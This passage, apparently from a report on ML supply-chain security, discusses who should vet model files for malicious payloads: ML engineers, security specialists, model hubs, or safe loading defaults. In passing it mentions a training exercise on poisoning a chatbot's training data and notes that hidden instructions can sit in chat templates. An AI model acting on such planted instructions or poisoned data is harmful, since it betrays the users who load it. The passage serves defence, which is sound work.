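A language model could explain an instruction listing to someone who cannot read one. The best evidence from 2026 comes from tests of automated scanners such as DITTO, whose accuracy depended heavily on its language model. These tests measured the scanners' verdicts, and no published study seems to have tested whether ML engineers make better decisions with such explanations.

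The practitioners at the 2025 meeting doubted that AI tools could make up for missing expertise. According to Rahman and colleagues, they found generative AI useful only to developers with enough experience, since others might misunderstand its suggestions or follow insecure advice. They also complained that it produced large amounts of output that was hard to review. They were discussing software development in general, but a confident explanation of a malicious file would raise the same problems. An assistant would be more useful if it pointed to the exact instructions behind its conclusion, so that a second person could check them.

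### Who should vet the files

One option is to train the ML team, whose members choose the models, know the libraries and are present when a warning appears. Several of the professionals surveyed by Kakkad and colleagues recommended technical training for ML engineers. In the same study, 15 students tried two security exercises, one of which involved poisoning a chatbot's training data. Afterwards, more students saw a connection between ML and security. But ten of the 15 already specialised in information security, and the study measured their attitudes, not their ability to find an attack. Engineers may also forget their training if they have to interpret a pickle listing only once or twice a year.

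Other professionals in the survey preferred to hire security experts. These experts are more likely to know how to isolate a file and recognise a payload, but they may not know which functions a speech or vision library normally uses. They may also become involved late. Practitioners at the 2025 meeting said that developers usually choose software components themselves and that security teams step in only when a tool reports a problem. For a model like `ner-english-fast`, a security specialist could identify the suspicious calls, and an ML engineer who knows Flair could explain whether the library needs them.

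Hubs could spare teams much of this repeated work by reviewing models themselves. If clearing a model took two hours and 1,000 teams used it, one review by the hub would replace 2,000 hours of work. Siddiq and colleagues argue that hubs should go beyond warnings by isolating untrusted code, checking where files come from and examining uploads more strictly. In October 2025, none of the five hubs they studied isolated custom code. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed every contribution, but the hub had 16 repositories, compared with Hugging Face's 2.1 million.

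A hub could start by vetting its most popular models. Participants at the 2025 meeting wanted large platforms to publish vetted sets of software libraries so that smaller teams would not have to evaluate everything themselves, and the same approach could work for models. The hub would have to publish a hash for each vetted file and state what its reviewers had checked, because people may otherwise assume its approval covers more than it does.

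Nguyen and colleagues favour safer defaults and warnings at the point of use. Programs written with many different libraries call the same few Hugging Face functions to download models, so a warning in those functions would reach developers who never visit the model's web page. For ordinary software, tools such as `pip-audit` already alert developers to components with known flaws, but Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. The warnings would need to be accurate, because developers who saw one every time they loaded a harmless YOLO model would soon learn to dismiss them.

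Safe defaults should probably come first, because they protect people who know nothing about file security, and many developers keep the default settings. But defaults can be turned off, as Flair did with PyTorch's restriction so that its models would load, and no loading default will reveal a hidden instruction in a chat template. Someone still has to review the exceptions, and an ML team that doesn't know what `weights_only` does may not realise it has disabled a protection.
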